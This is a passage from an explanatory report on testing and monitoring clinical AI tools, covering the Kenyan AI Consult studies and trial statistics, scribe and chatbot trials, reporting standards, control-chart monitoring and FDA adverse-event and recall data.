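The figures probably overstate how much careful testing happens before launch. The 2025 questionnaire asks whether hospitals used their own data, but not how thorough the tests were or whether they took place before launch. A hospital that looked at 20 old charts could give the same answer as one that ran a six-month silent trial.

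The 2025 survey had separate questions about testing predictive and generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues analyzed only the answers about adoption. The latest published figures on testing are therefore for 2024 and exclude generative tools. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions about AI in its 2026 survey.

### Whether small hospitals can afford it

One objection is that small hospitals don't have the staff for this testing. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally. Health systems often have more money than a lone rural hospital, but only half of their finance chiefs said in 2025 that they had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. If regulators required a full silent trial for every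 tool, some small hospitals might have to go without tools that would help their patients.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a tool quickly, a problem that more funding can't fix. A rural hospital with 20 beds and ten sepsis cases a year would take three and a half years to collect the 35 cases needed for even a rough estimate of sensitivity.

Shared testing addresses both problems. Ten such hospitals could collect 35 cases in about four months and divide the cost of reviewing them. Conteh and colleagues call for standard procedures and targeted help for hospitals with few resources, and point to MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI across institutions. Richwine and colleagues mention the Health AI Partnership, whose network helps hospitals put AI into practice, and suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build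 the capacity they need.

However, a shared test can't replace every local check. If another hospital had tested the kidney model on JPEG images, it would have found nothing wrong. Failures of that kind can often be found with few cases. The model flagged every kidney, so 20 or 30 local cases would have been enough to reveal the problem. A small hospital could reasonably rely on a shared service to estimate accuracy and differences between patient groups, and spend a day or two checking that the tool reads the hospital's own records correctly.

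## Running a prospective trial and reading its result

A silent trial doesn't show how clinicians respond to a tool's warnings, so the next step is a prospective trial. Two studies tested AI Consult, the decision-support tool from Kenya, in live care at the same chain of clinics. Clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in the first study, but the patients of clinicians who had it did not clearly do better in the second.

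### The first study of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. The AI Consult software runs in the background of the health record. Whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

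*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the records. The table shows how much less common errors were with the tool, after clinicians had a month to get used to it.

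| Kind of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% fewer | 47% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 10% fewer | 10% fewer | 14% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer | 19% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 13% fewer | 22% fewer | 19% fewer |

By the physicians' ratings, the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits, or about 7 per 100. Since that was a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But they often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.22 to 0.29.

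A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the written record. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician without the tool asked about a child's fever but didn't write it down, a rater might count an error that never happened. This would most affect history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest.

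The LLM ratings may have shown larger effects than the physicians' ratings partly because clinicians with the tool had revised their notes until they passed one OpenAI model's checks, and two other OpenAI models then scored those notes. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so the physicians' ratings are safer to quote.

The 13% reduction in treatment errors also reflects Penda's efforts to get clinicians to act on the tool's alerts. In the first month the reduction was only 4%, which could have been chance, and clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as those who couldn't see them. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool, compared with 40% without it. A clinic that installs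 similar software without such efforts should expect results closer to the first month's.

The patients' own reports were inconclusive. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. Such reports can also be misleading. Patients prescribed inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because many had wanted an antibiotic and were content once they got one.

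Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. They also found two cases in which a patient died and the tool had generated relevant red alerts. One patient's clinician was in the group that couldn't see alerts, and the other patient died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. The first case shows why a silent trial needs a plan for urgent warnings.

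OpenAI paid for this study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. This involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but it was a good reason for a more independent trial.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

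The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, then judged each reported event.

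| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When failures are as rare as 2%, odds and risk are nearly the same, so 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval runs from about 45% fewer to 8% more. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

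This result is not statistically significant, but it isn't evidence that the tool has no effect. A very large benefit is unlikely, and so is a large increase in treatment failures, but a modest benefit remains quite possible.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw rates suggest that patients did slightly worse with AI Consult, while the adjusted ratio suggests that they did better. The likeliest explanation is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. The trial had almost equal numbers of officers and patients in each arm overall, but not within each clinic. These four clinics had some of the most uneven splits:

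| Clinic | Patients with AI Consult | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |

Suppose that treatment often fails at one clinic, perhaps because its patients are sicker, and that most of the patients there happen to be in the tool group. The tool can then look harmful overall even if it helps at every clinic, as in this invented example:

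| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis reduces the problem by giving more weight to comparisons between patients at the same clinic. It also keeps one busy officer with unusually many failures from dominating the result.

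The article doesn't give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation isn't confirmed. Agweyu and colleagues do report that the estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. These results are weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Publishing the raw counts for each clinic would show whether the explanation is correct.

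Future trials can avoid most of this by randomizing officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did for the first study. Reports should also include the adjusted figure. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, gives only the 2.2% and 2.0%, so a reader could easily conclude that the tool had made things slightly worse.

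### What changed in the clinics

The physicians on the trial's expert panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and preferred those written with AI Consult. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, compared with 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. All three differences were very unlikely to have arisen by chance alone.

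But the researchers also looked at what officers had done for patients with particular conditions, and there the tool made little visible difference:

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who were given antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Antimalarials given without a positive malaria test | 20% | 24% |
| New diagnoses of high blood pressure in adults | 4.7% | 5.5% |
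| Newly diagnosed patients who started blood pressure treatment | 17% | 24% |
| Malnutrition diagnoses in young children assessed for it | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and some groups were small. The antimalarial figures come from 59 patients. Still, if treatment plans had improved as much as the panel's ratings suggest, we would expect to see some sign of it here. The record system let officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some notes may have improved more than the care they described.

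The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions about the advice unjustified.

So the main obstacle seems to have been getting officers to act on good advice. In the first study, Penda had coached clinicians and compared them with their peers, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues defend this as a test of ordinary working conditions, but it also means the trial didn't measure what the tool could achieve with strong support from managers.

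The trial's timing may also have hidden some of the benefit. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably been using it the week before. Korom and colleagues had found signs that clinicians learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed about the same among the others. If officers retained what they had learned, the difference between the trial's two groups would shrink.

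The review of red alerts also leaves out the errors the tool missed. The first study gives some idea of how common these were. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last signal about treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. An officer who took a green signal as approval would therefore often have been wrong by the panel's standards.

### Safety and cost

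Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths) to AI Consult. The article's abstract therefore describes the tool as safe, but the discussion notes that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

Even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients in its group, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 3 in 4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial can't rule out around 250 serious harms a year from the tool. There may well be none, but finding out would take reports from much wider use.

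Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, perhaps because officers chose cheaper drugs, so the tool may have saved more than the model cost to run. But the researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and the $0.04 doesn't include building the software, connecting it to the record system or training staff.

It also leaves out clinicians' time. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, and the extra time probably cost Penda more than the computing. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Officers may have become quicker with the tool or spent less time on its advice. Patient satisfaction scores were also the same in both groups.

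### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect from a tool whose advice clinicians can ignore. A smaller benefit might still be worthwhile for software that costs $0.04 per patient, but detecting it would require a much larger trial.

For a failure rate of p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each arm is approximately:

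n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0167) / 0.003², or about 31,700 patients per arm. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

That number assumes that patients' results are independent. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, since some officers are better than others, so each additional patient of the same officer adds less information. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per officer and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between officers. With the trial's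 91 patients per officer and an assumed ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1.9.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per arm, if independent | Patients per arm, with 91 per officer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.7% | 31,700 | 60,200 |

The middle row matches the trial's best estimate of 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is exactly right, a trial would need about 41,000 patients in total to have a good chance of confirming it. Confirming the effect in the bottom row would take about 120,000. The ICC of 0.01 is an assumption, but with the design effect of 1.5 that Agweyu and colleagues used in their planning, the total would still be 95,000.

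The article's similar estimate, that more than 100,000 patients might be necessary, refers to detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospitalization and death. By the formula above, 100,000 independent patients would be enough to detect a fall in those events from 0.37% to about 0.27%.

Extending the trial at Penda wouldn't have enabled it to detect a fall to 1.7%. However many patients an officer sees, those patients provide no more information than 1/ICC independent patients, where ICC is the intracluster correlation. That is 100 patients if the ICC is 0.01, so 51 officers per arm could provide the equivalent of at most 5,100. Detecting the fall would take at least 317 officers per arm, or about 660 if each saw 91 patients. Penda has little more than 100 officers in total, so several networks would have to run the trial together.

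By the same arithmetic, a conventional trial would not work in the example clinic with eight clinicians. Each has about 1,250 visits a year, which makes the design effect 13.5. Four clinicians with the kidney warnings would have 5,000 visits in total, but these would provide only as much information as 370 independent visits. A better plan would be to switch the warnings on for one clinician at a time, in random order, and compare each clinician's orders before and after. This removes the effect of permanent differences between clinicians, and the random order helps to separate the tool's effect from other changes during the year. This design could probably detect a halving of risky orders.

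### Whether to judge a tool by process or by outcome

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, calls the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's release. The researchers think the tool improved clinicians' decisions but that such gains are hard to turn into measurable benefits for patients. One reason, according to co-author Alastair Denniston, is that many people who visit a primary care clinic have conditions that clear up by themselves, so they recover whether or not the officer chose the best treatment.

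If a trial measures treatment failure and 98% of patients avoid it anyway, their visits add very little information about the tool, even if it corrected a mistake in many of them. Process measures can use every visit, which is a serious argument for using them to judge such tools. Agweyu and colleagues say it remains an open question which main outcome suits a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care.

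Untreated high blood pressure rarely harms anyone within two weeks but can cause a stroke ten years later. A trial that counts only outcomes within 14 days would therefore show almost no benefit from AI Consult detecting it. Following patients for ten years is unrealistic because the software would be obsolete long before the trial ended.

However, some process measures are more trustworthy than others. Ratings of notes improved in both Kenyan studies, but a tool that prompts people to write better notes can raise those ratings without improving care. The share of patients who start blood pressure treatment is harder to raise without changing their care, and other research has linked that treatment to fewer strokes. Measures like this would make better main outcomes than a general rating of the record. They didn't improve in the trial, which is a reason to doubt that AI Consult had much effect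 on these patients' care, although the numbers were too small to be sure.

A composite such as treatment failure mixes different kinds of events. It counts an inappropriate prescription, which is a process measure, the same as a death. Researchers can partly fix this by reporting each component separately, even if they can test only the composite.

### Other clinics and newer models

Penda is a private, urban network with regular audits and feedback for clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with weaker systems, where there are more errors to catch. It could also help less there, because those clinics may lack the reliable electronic records Penda had, a team that can refine the alerts, and managers who want the project to work. Only a trial in such a clinic could show which effect is stronger.

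The trial tested AI Consult with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which was 13 months old when the article appeared. Later models score much higher on medical benchmarks. The researchers describe their results as a reference point for that moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A vendor with a newer model can fairly say the trial didn't test its product, but then it can't cite the trial as evidence that its product is safe.

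A better model may also change the result less than its benchmark scores suggest. Nine out of ten red alerts were already safe and appropriate, and officers usually followed them only in part or not at all. A newer model could catch more of the errors that AI Consult missed, and its advice might be more persuasive. But if officers keep ignoring good advice, most of the benefit will be lost.

### Trials of scribes and chatbots

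Trials of ambient scribes have mostly measured effects on clinicians. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), published in *NEJM AI*, Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. The main outcome was time spent writing notes. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the trial covered 72,000 visits, and physicians with Nabla reduced their writing time by nearly 10% compared with physicians working as usual. Both products also showed possible benefits for burnout, measured by questionnaire. Physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for it may have influenced their answers.

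A smaller randomized trial at UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, involved 66 physicians and other practitioners. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* compares such trials to those required for a new drug. The comparison is limited because a drug trial would normally measure patients' health.

Time savings may not explain the improvements in well-being either. A comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians found only modest reductions in documentation time. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, says these reductions are unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even if it takes almost as long.

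*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the chatbot PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. The patient talks to PreA for about three and a half minutes, and the specialist then receives a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. One group of patients used PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third didn't use it.

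| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of the report's value (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Patients who used PreA on their own got similar results to those who had help from staff, which suggests that hospitals could offer PreA without hiring more people. The 29% reduction in consultation time slightly overstates the time saved, because specialists also spent longer reading the reports beforehand. With reading time included, the reduction is about 24%.

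The specialists' ratings are less impressive than they look because the "report" in the group without PreA contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any report with useful information would have scored higher. A short paper questionnaire would have been a more demanding comparison.

Tao and colleagues also didn't measure whether patients got healthier. A shorter consultation is good if the specialist gets the same information faster, but bad if it leaves no time for a symptom the patient was embarrassed to type. The researchers found no detectable difference between the groups in the specialists' notes, which is somewhat reassuring, but many of the notes were incomplete and might not reveal a problem.

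### Where patient outcomes are easier to measure

Patient outcomes are a more practical choice where serious events are common and the tool leads directly to action. Many hospitals have a rapid response team that goes to patients who suddenly get worse. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert system that calls this team automatically. The automatic calls were associated with more team visits and fewer inpatient deaths.

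This is closer to what patients care about than anything the scribe trials measured. But an association is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because a hospital that introduces such alerts may also be improving its care in other ways. Still, the result shows that researchers can sometimes go beyond process measures. An alert that sends a team to a patient's bedside has fewer chances to be ignored than a coloured signal on a busy officer's screen.

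### What the reporting standards require

DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard from 2022, helps readers judge early, small-scale tests of AI decision support in live care. Researchers following it should describe the tool's intended use, its users and their training, and how it fitted into the workflow. They should also report any changes to the tool during the study, how often users agreed with it, what errors and safety problems occurred, and how easy it was to use.

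CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the general standard for reporting randomized trials. Researchers must state which version of the AI system they used, how they obtained its input data, and what they did when data were missing or poor. They must also describe the skills users needed, the system's output, and how that output contributed to decisions. They must report an analysis of the system's errors or explain why they didn't do one, and say whether others can access the system.

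Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, and their co-author Xiaoxuan Liu led the work on that standard. The article gives the model release and its settings, and the full instructions to the model are public, so another team could rebuild something close to the tool, at least while OpenAI still offers that release. The review of 1,000 red alerts serves as an error analysis only for what the tool flagged. A complete analysis would also have needed a sample of green signals.

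Korom and colleagues used SQUIRE 2.0, a standard for quality-improvement studies, but their paper also includes much of the information that DECIDE-AI recommends, such as the slow responses in the first weeks, the changes to the alerts and the coaching. Many trial reports leave out these details, which are useful to a clinic that wants to copy the project.

Neither DECIDE-AI nor CONSORT-AI sets a minimum for the quality of the trial. A study can report every item and still have too few patients, a weak comparison group or an outcome that matters little. For studies of language models, McKinney and colleagues recommend using a third standard, TRIPOD-LLM, as a checklist during study design. That is sensible advice for all three standards, because researchers can't add a missing error analysis or a fairer comparison group after the trial ends.

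## Monitoring performance, harm and clinicians' reliance after launch

The randomized trial of AI Consult enrolled patients for about three months, but a clinic may keep a tool for years. In that time the tool can get worse, harm someone or change how clinicians work, so the clinic needs its own ways to detect this.

### What a clinic can watch

The table uses the kidney warnings to compare the main signals.

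| Signal | Example | How soon it shows a problem | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of charts in which the software finds a kidney result | Hours or days | Bad advice based on good data |
| Outputs | Warnings per 100 visits | Days | Whether the warnings are right |
| Overrides | Share of warnings that clinicians dismiss | Days or weeks | Whether the clinician or the tool was right |
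| Complaints | A doctor reports a warning about the wrong drug | Unpredictable | Errors that nobody notices |
| Incidents | A patient's kidneys fail after a missed warning | After the harm, if someone reports it | Slow harm and most near misses |
| Confirmed outcomes | Kidney injuries within three months | Months | Small changes in rare events |
| Results by patient group | Any of these for patients over 75 | Later than the overall figure | Problems in very small or unrecorded groups |

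The signals that arrive soonest are the least direct measures of patients' health. If the share of charts with a kidney result falls from 95% to 40%, someone can call the laboratory the same day, but the drop doesn't show whether any patient got the wrong drug.

Changed inputs don't always lead to worse advice either. Among the studies El Arab and colleagues reviewed, Schinkel and colleagues (2023) monitored a tool for deciding which patients need blood cultures, and its performance stayed stable as its clinical setting changed. Kore and colleagues (2024) found clinically meaningful shifts in medical images with no obvious change in overall performance. A clinic would have missed those shifts if it monitored only overall performance, and might have raised a false alarm if it monitored only the inputs.

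The choice of accuracy measure also matters. If a model starts to double every patient's predicted risk, it still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change. But a clinic that acts on any predicted risk above 20% will treat many more people. This failure seems to be common. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2021 review by Guo and colleagues, in which studies of ageing models reported worse calibration more often than worse ranking.

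A clinic that uses an AI scribe can track the length of notes, the share without a treatment plan, and how much of each draft doctors change. If doctors used to change 15% of the words and now change 3%, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. Comparing a few dozen signed notes with their recordings would show which is more likely.

### When acting on advice changes the outcome

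Confirmed outcomes look like the best test of a predictive tool, but staff who act on its predictions create the feedback loop described earlier. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to have a kidney injury, and staff then prevent two-thirds of the injuries in that group:

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff act on the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries among the 100 flagged patients | 30 | 10 |
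| Injuries among the 900 others | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flagged patients who are injured | 30% | 10% |
| Share of injured patients whom the model flagged | 63% | 36% |

The model is the same in both columns, and in the second it has helped to prevent 20 injuries, but it appears to have become much worse on both accuracy measures. If the developers retrained it on the new data, it could learn that these patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. Kim and colleagues found that monitoring that accounts for this feedback loop can prevent harmful retraining.

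Clinicians' responses to a model can also make it look better than it is. If doctors order more blood tests for flagged patients, they will find mild kidney injuries that they would have missed in everyone else. Similarly, a hospital might check a tool that detects brain haemorrhages against radiologists' final reports, but a radiologist who has seen the tool's answer may repeat its mistake.

Comparing patients whose doctors followed a warning with those whose doctors ignored it can be misleading, because doctors may ignore warnings mainly for patients who seem healthy. Withholding a small random share of warnings would give a fair comparison, but it is hard to justify once the clinic believes the warnings prevent harm. A more practical method is to have reviewers judge a sample of orders using only what was known at the time. They can decide whether an ibuprofen order was risky, regardless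 of what later happened to the patient's kidneys.

### How quickly a control chart detects more errors

Reviewers' counts vary from week to week by chance, so the clinic needs a rule for deciding when an increase is real. A control chart plots the error rate each week and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit, usually set three standard errors above the normal rate:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

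Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of notes reviewed each week. With 500 notes and a normal rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points and the limit is about 3.9%, so the alarm goes off at 20 errors, compared with 10 in an average week.

Suppose an update to a scribe raises the true error rate to 3%. The average week now has 15 errors, which is below the limit. The count reaches 20 or more by chance in only about one week in eight, so detection takes eight weeks on average and has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than four months.

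With 50 notes a week, the limit rises to 7.9%, or four errors. That rule takes 16 weeks on average to detect the same change and gives a false alarm about once a year. Raising the limit to five errors makes false alarms as rare as with 500 notes, but detection then takes more than a year.

| | 500 notes, alarm at 20 errors | 50 notes, alarm at 4 errors | 50 notes, alarm at 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
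| Average time between false alarms | 6 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| Average time to detect a rise to 3% | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Average time to detect a rise to 6% | 1 week | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

The example clinic has only about 190 visits a week, so it can't review 500 notes a week. Even 50 would take a doctor about four hours at five minutes each. A clinic of this size can expect to catch a tripling of errors within weeks, but it can't rely on note review to catch a small increase. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart helps somewhat because it adds up each week's excess over the normal rate, which shows a small, lasting rise sooner.

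These figures hold only if the clinic knows its normal rate. If it has measured 2% on only 500 notes, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, and a later 3% might not be a rise. The notes also have to be a random sample. An LLM judge could check every note at low cost, but the clinic would have to keep the judge unchanged, since a new version might find more errors in notes that are no worse.

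### Results by patient group

A control chart for all patients is slow to show a problem that affects only one group. Suppose 50 of the 500 notes each week come from visits with an interpreter, and the error rate in those visits rises from 2% to 6%. The overall rate rises only to 2.4%, and the chart for all patients would take nearly a year on average to raise an alarm. A separate chart for the 50 interpreted visits, set to raise an alarm at four errors in a week, would take about three weeks.

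But giving each group its own chart produces more false alarms. A clinic with ten groups of this size would get one about every six weeks. It is better to choose two or three groups to chart in advance, based on a specific reason to expect trouble, and to check the others once or twice a year using all the data collected by then.

The clinic also has to measure the right thing. Conteh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, but would have made up 46.5% without the bias. (Conteh and colleagues misdescribe these figures as the share of Black patients who were eligible.) The algorithm predicted health spending, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A team that monitored only how accurately the algorithm predicted spending,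 even by race, could have missed the bias.

Few hospitals seem to have published work on monitoring fairness. In the 2024 review discussed next, only three of 39 sources dealt with it, and one of those described a method in clinical use.

### How much of the evidence comes from live care

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed those 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, only nine of the 39 (23%) described monitoring methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Andersen and colleagues found only one guideline, which gave little advice on specific measures or statistics. Most sources used familiar measures such as AUC and sensitivity with little justification.

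That review now mainly records where the field stood in 2023, but the two reviews from 2026 describe a broadly similar one. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* takes its main figures on monitoring from Andersen and colleagues. It also cites a 2025 review of drift by Silva and colleagues in which none of the included studies had tested a model in active clinical use.

In the other 2026 review, El Arab and colleagues call the evidence from live use limited but give no count. Judging by the review's descriptions, only three of the 18 studies clearly monitored tools that clinicians were using, two in radiology and one in skin lesion assessment. Schinkel and colleagues' study of a blood culture tool would be a fourth, but the tool's output was hidden from clinicians. The share is roughly a fifth, about the same as in 2024.

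There are only three live studies, but they are useful because they found problems that a test before launch could easily miss. Rohren and colleagues (2025) found that false alarms from a brain haemorrhage detector varied with the make of the scanner. Thomas and colleagues (2023) had consultants recheck skin lesions the software had assessed, and they tracked patients who came back. This is one of the few ways to find cancers that a tool has missed. None of the three studies compared one way of monitoring with another, so they can't show which protects patients best.

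### What adverse-event databases record

When a device harms a patient in the United States, the report goes to the FDA's MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices.

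Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The article also says that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, which is hard to reconcile with its table, where the four largest product categories add up to 82%. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none.

The reports often lack basic details. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. The categories can also mislead. The database contained two deaths, both in users of the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the device was to blame. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a problem, but its investigation traced the error to a human analyst.

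The number of reports is also a poor guide to risk because nobody knows how often each device is used. A device may have many reports because it is widely used or because its manufacturer is conscientious about reporting. One remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

Better forms could fix some of this, but they wouldn't help with errors that are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If she doesn't have it, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients won't. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, but no single case would show this. Drift and poor results in one patient group are equally hard to report as individual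 events. A tool that doctors find useless and ignore will probably never appear in the database.

Newer studies also suggest that the databases miss a lot. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 15 months of authorization. Of those 43, 22 had no report in MAUDE or in a database of safety notices from 18 European countries. In an overlapping set of devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found no reported adverse events for 26 of the 40 that were recalled. Three-quarters of the recalls in that study were for software problems, including wrong medication doses and lost scans.

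Ren and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices with reports of problems in how people used them. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of these 31 devices (39%), compared with 3.6% of the rest. After adjustment for other factors, the hazard of recall was about three times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. Ren and colleagues write that this highlights "unique safety challenges of AI systems", but they had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't show that the challenges are unique. Recalls also seem to depend on hardware, with a rate of 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone.

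*From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% near misses. In most safety work, near misses far outnumber harms, so the low figure probably means staff rarely report them. The paper concludes that nobody can yet estimate how often AI harms patients.

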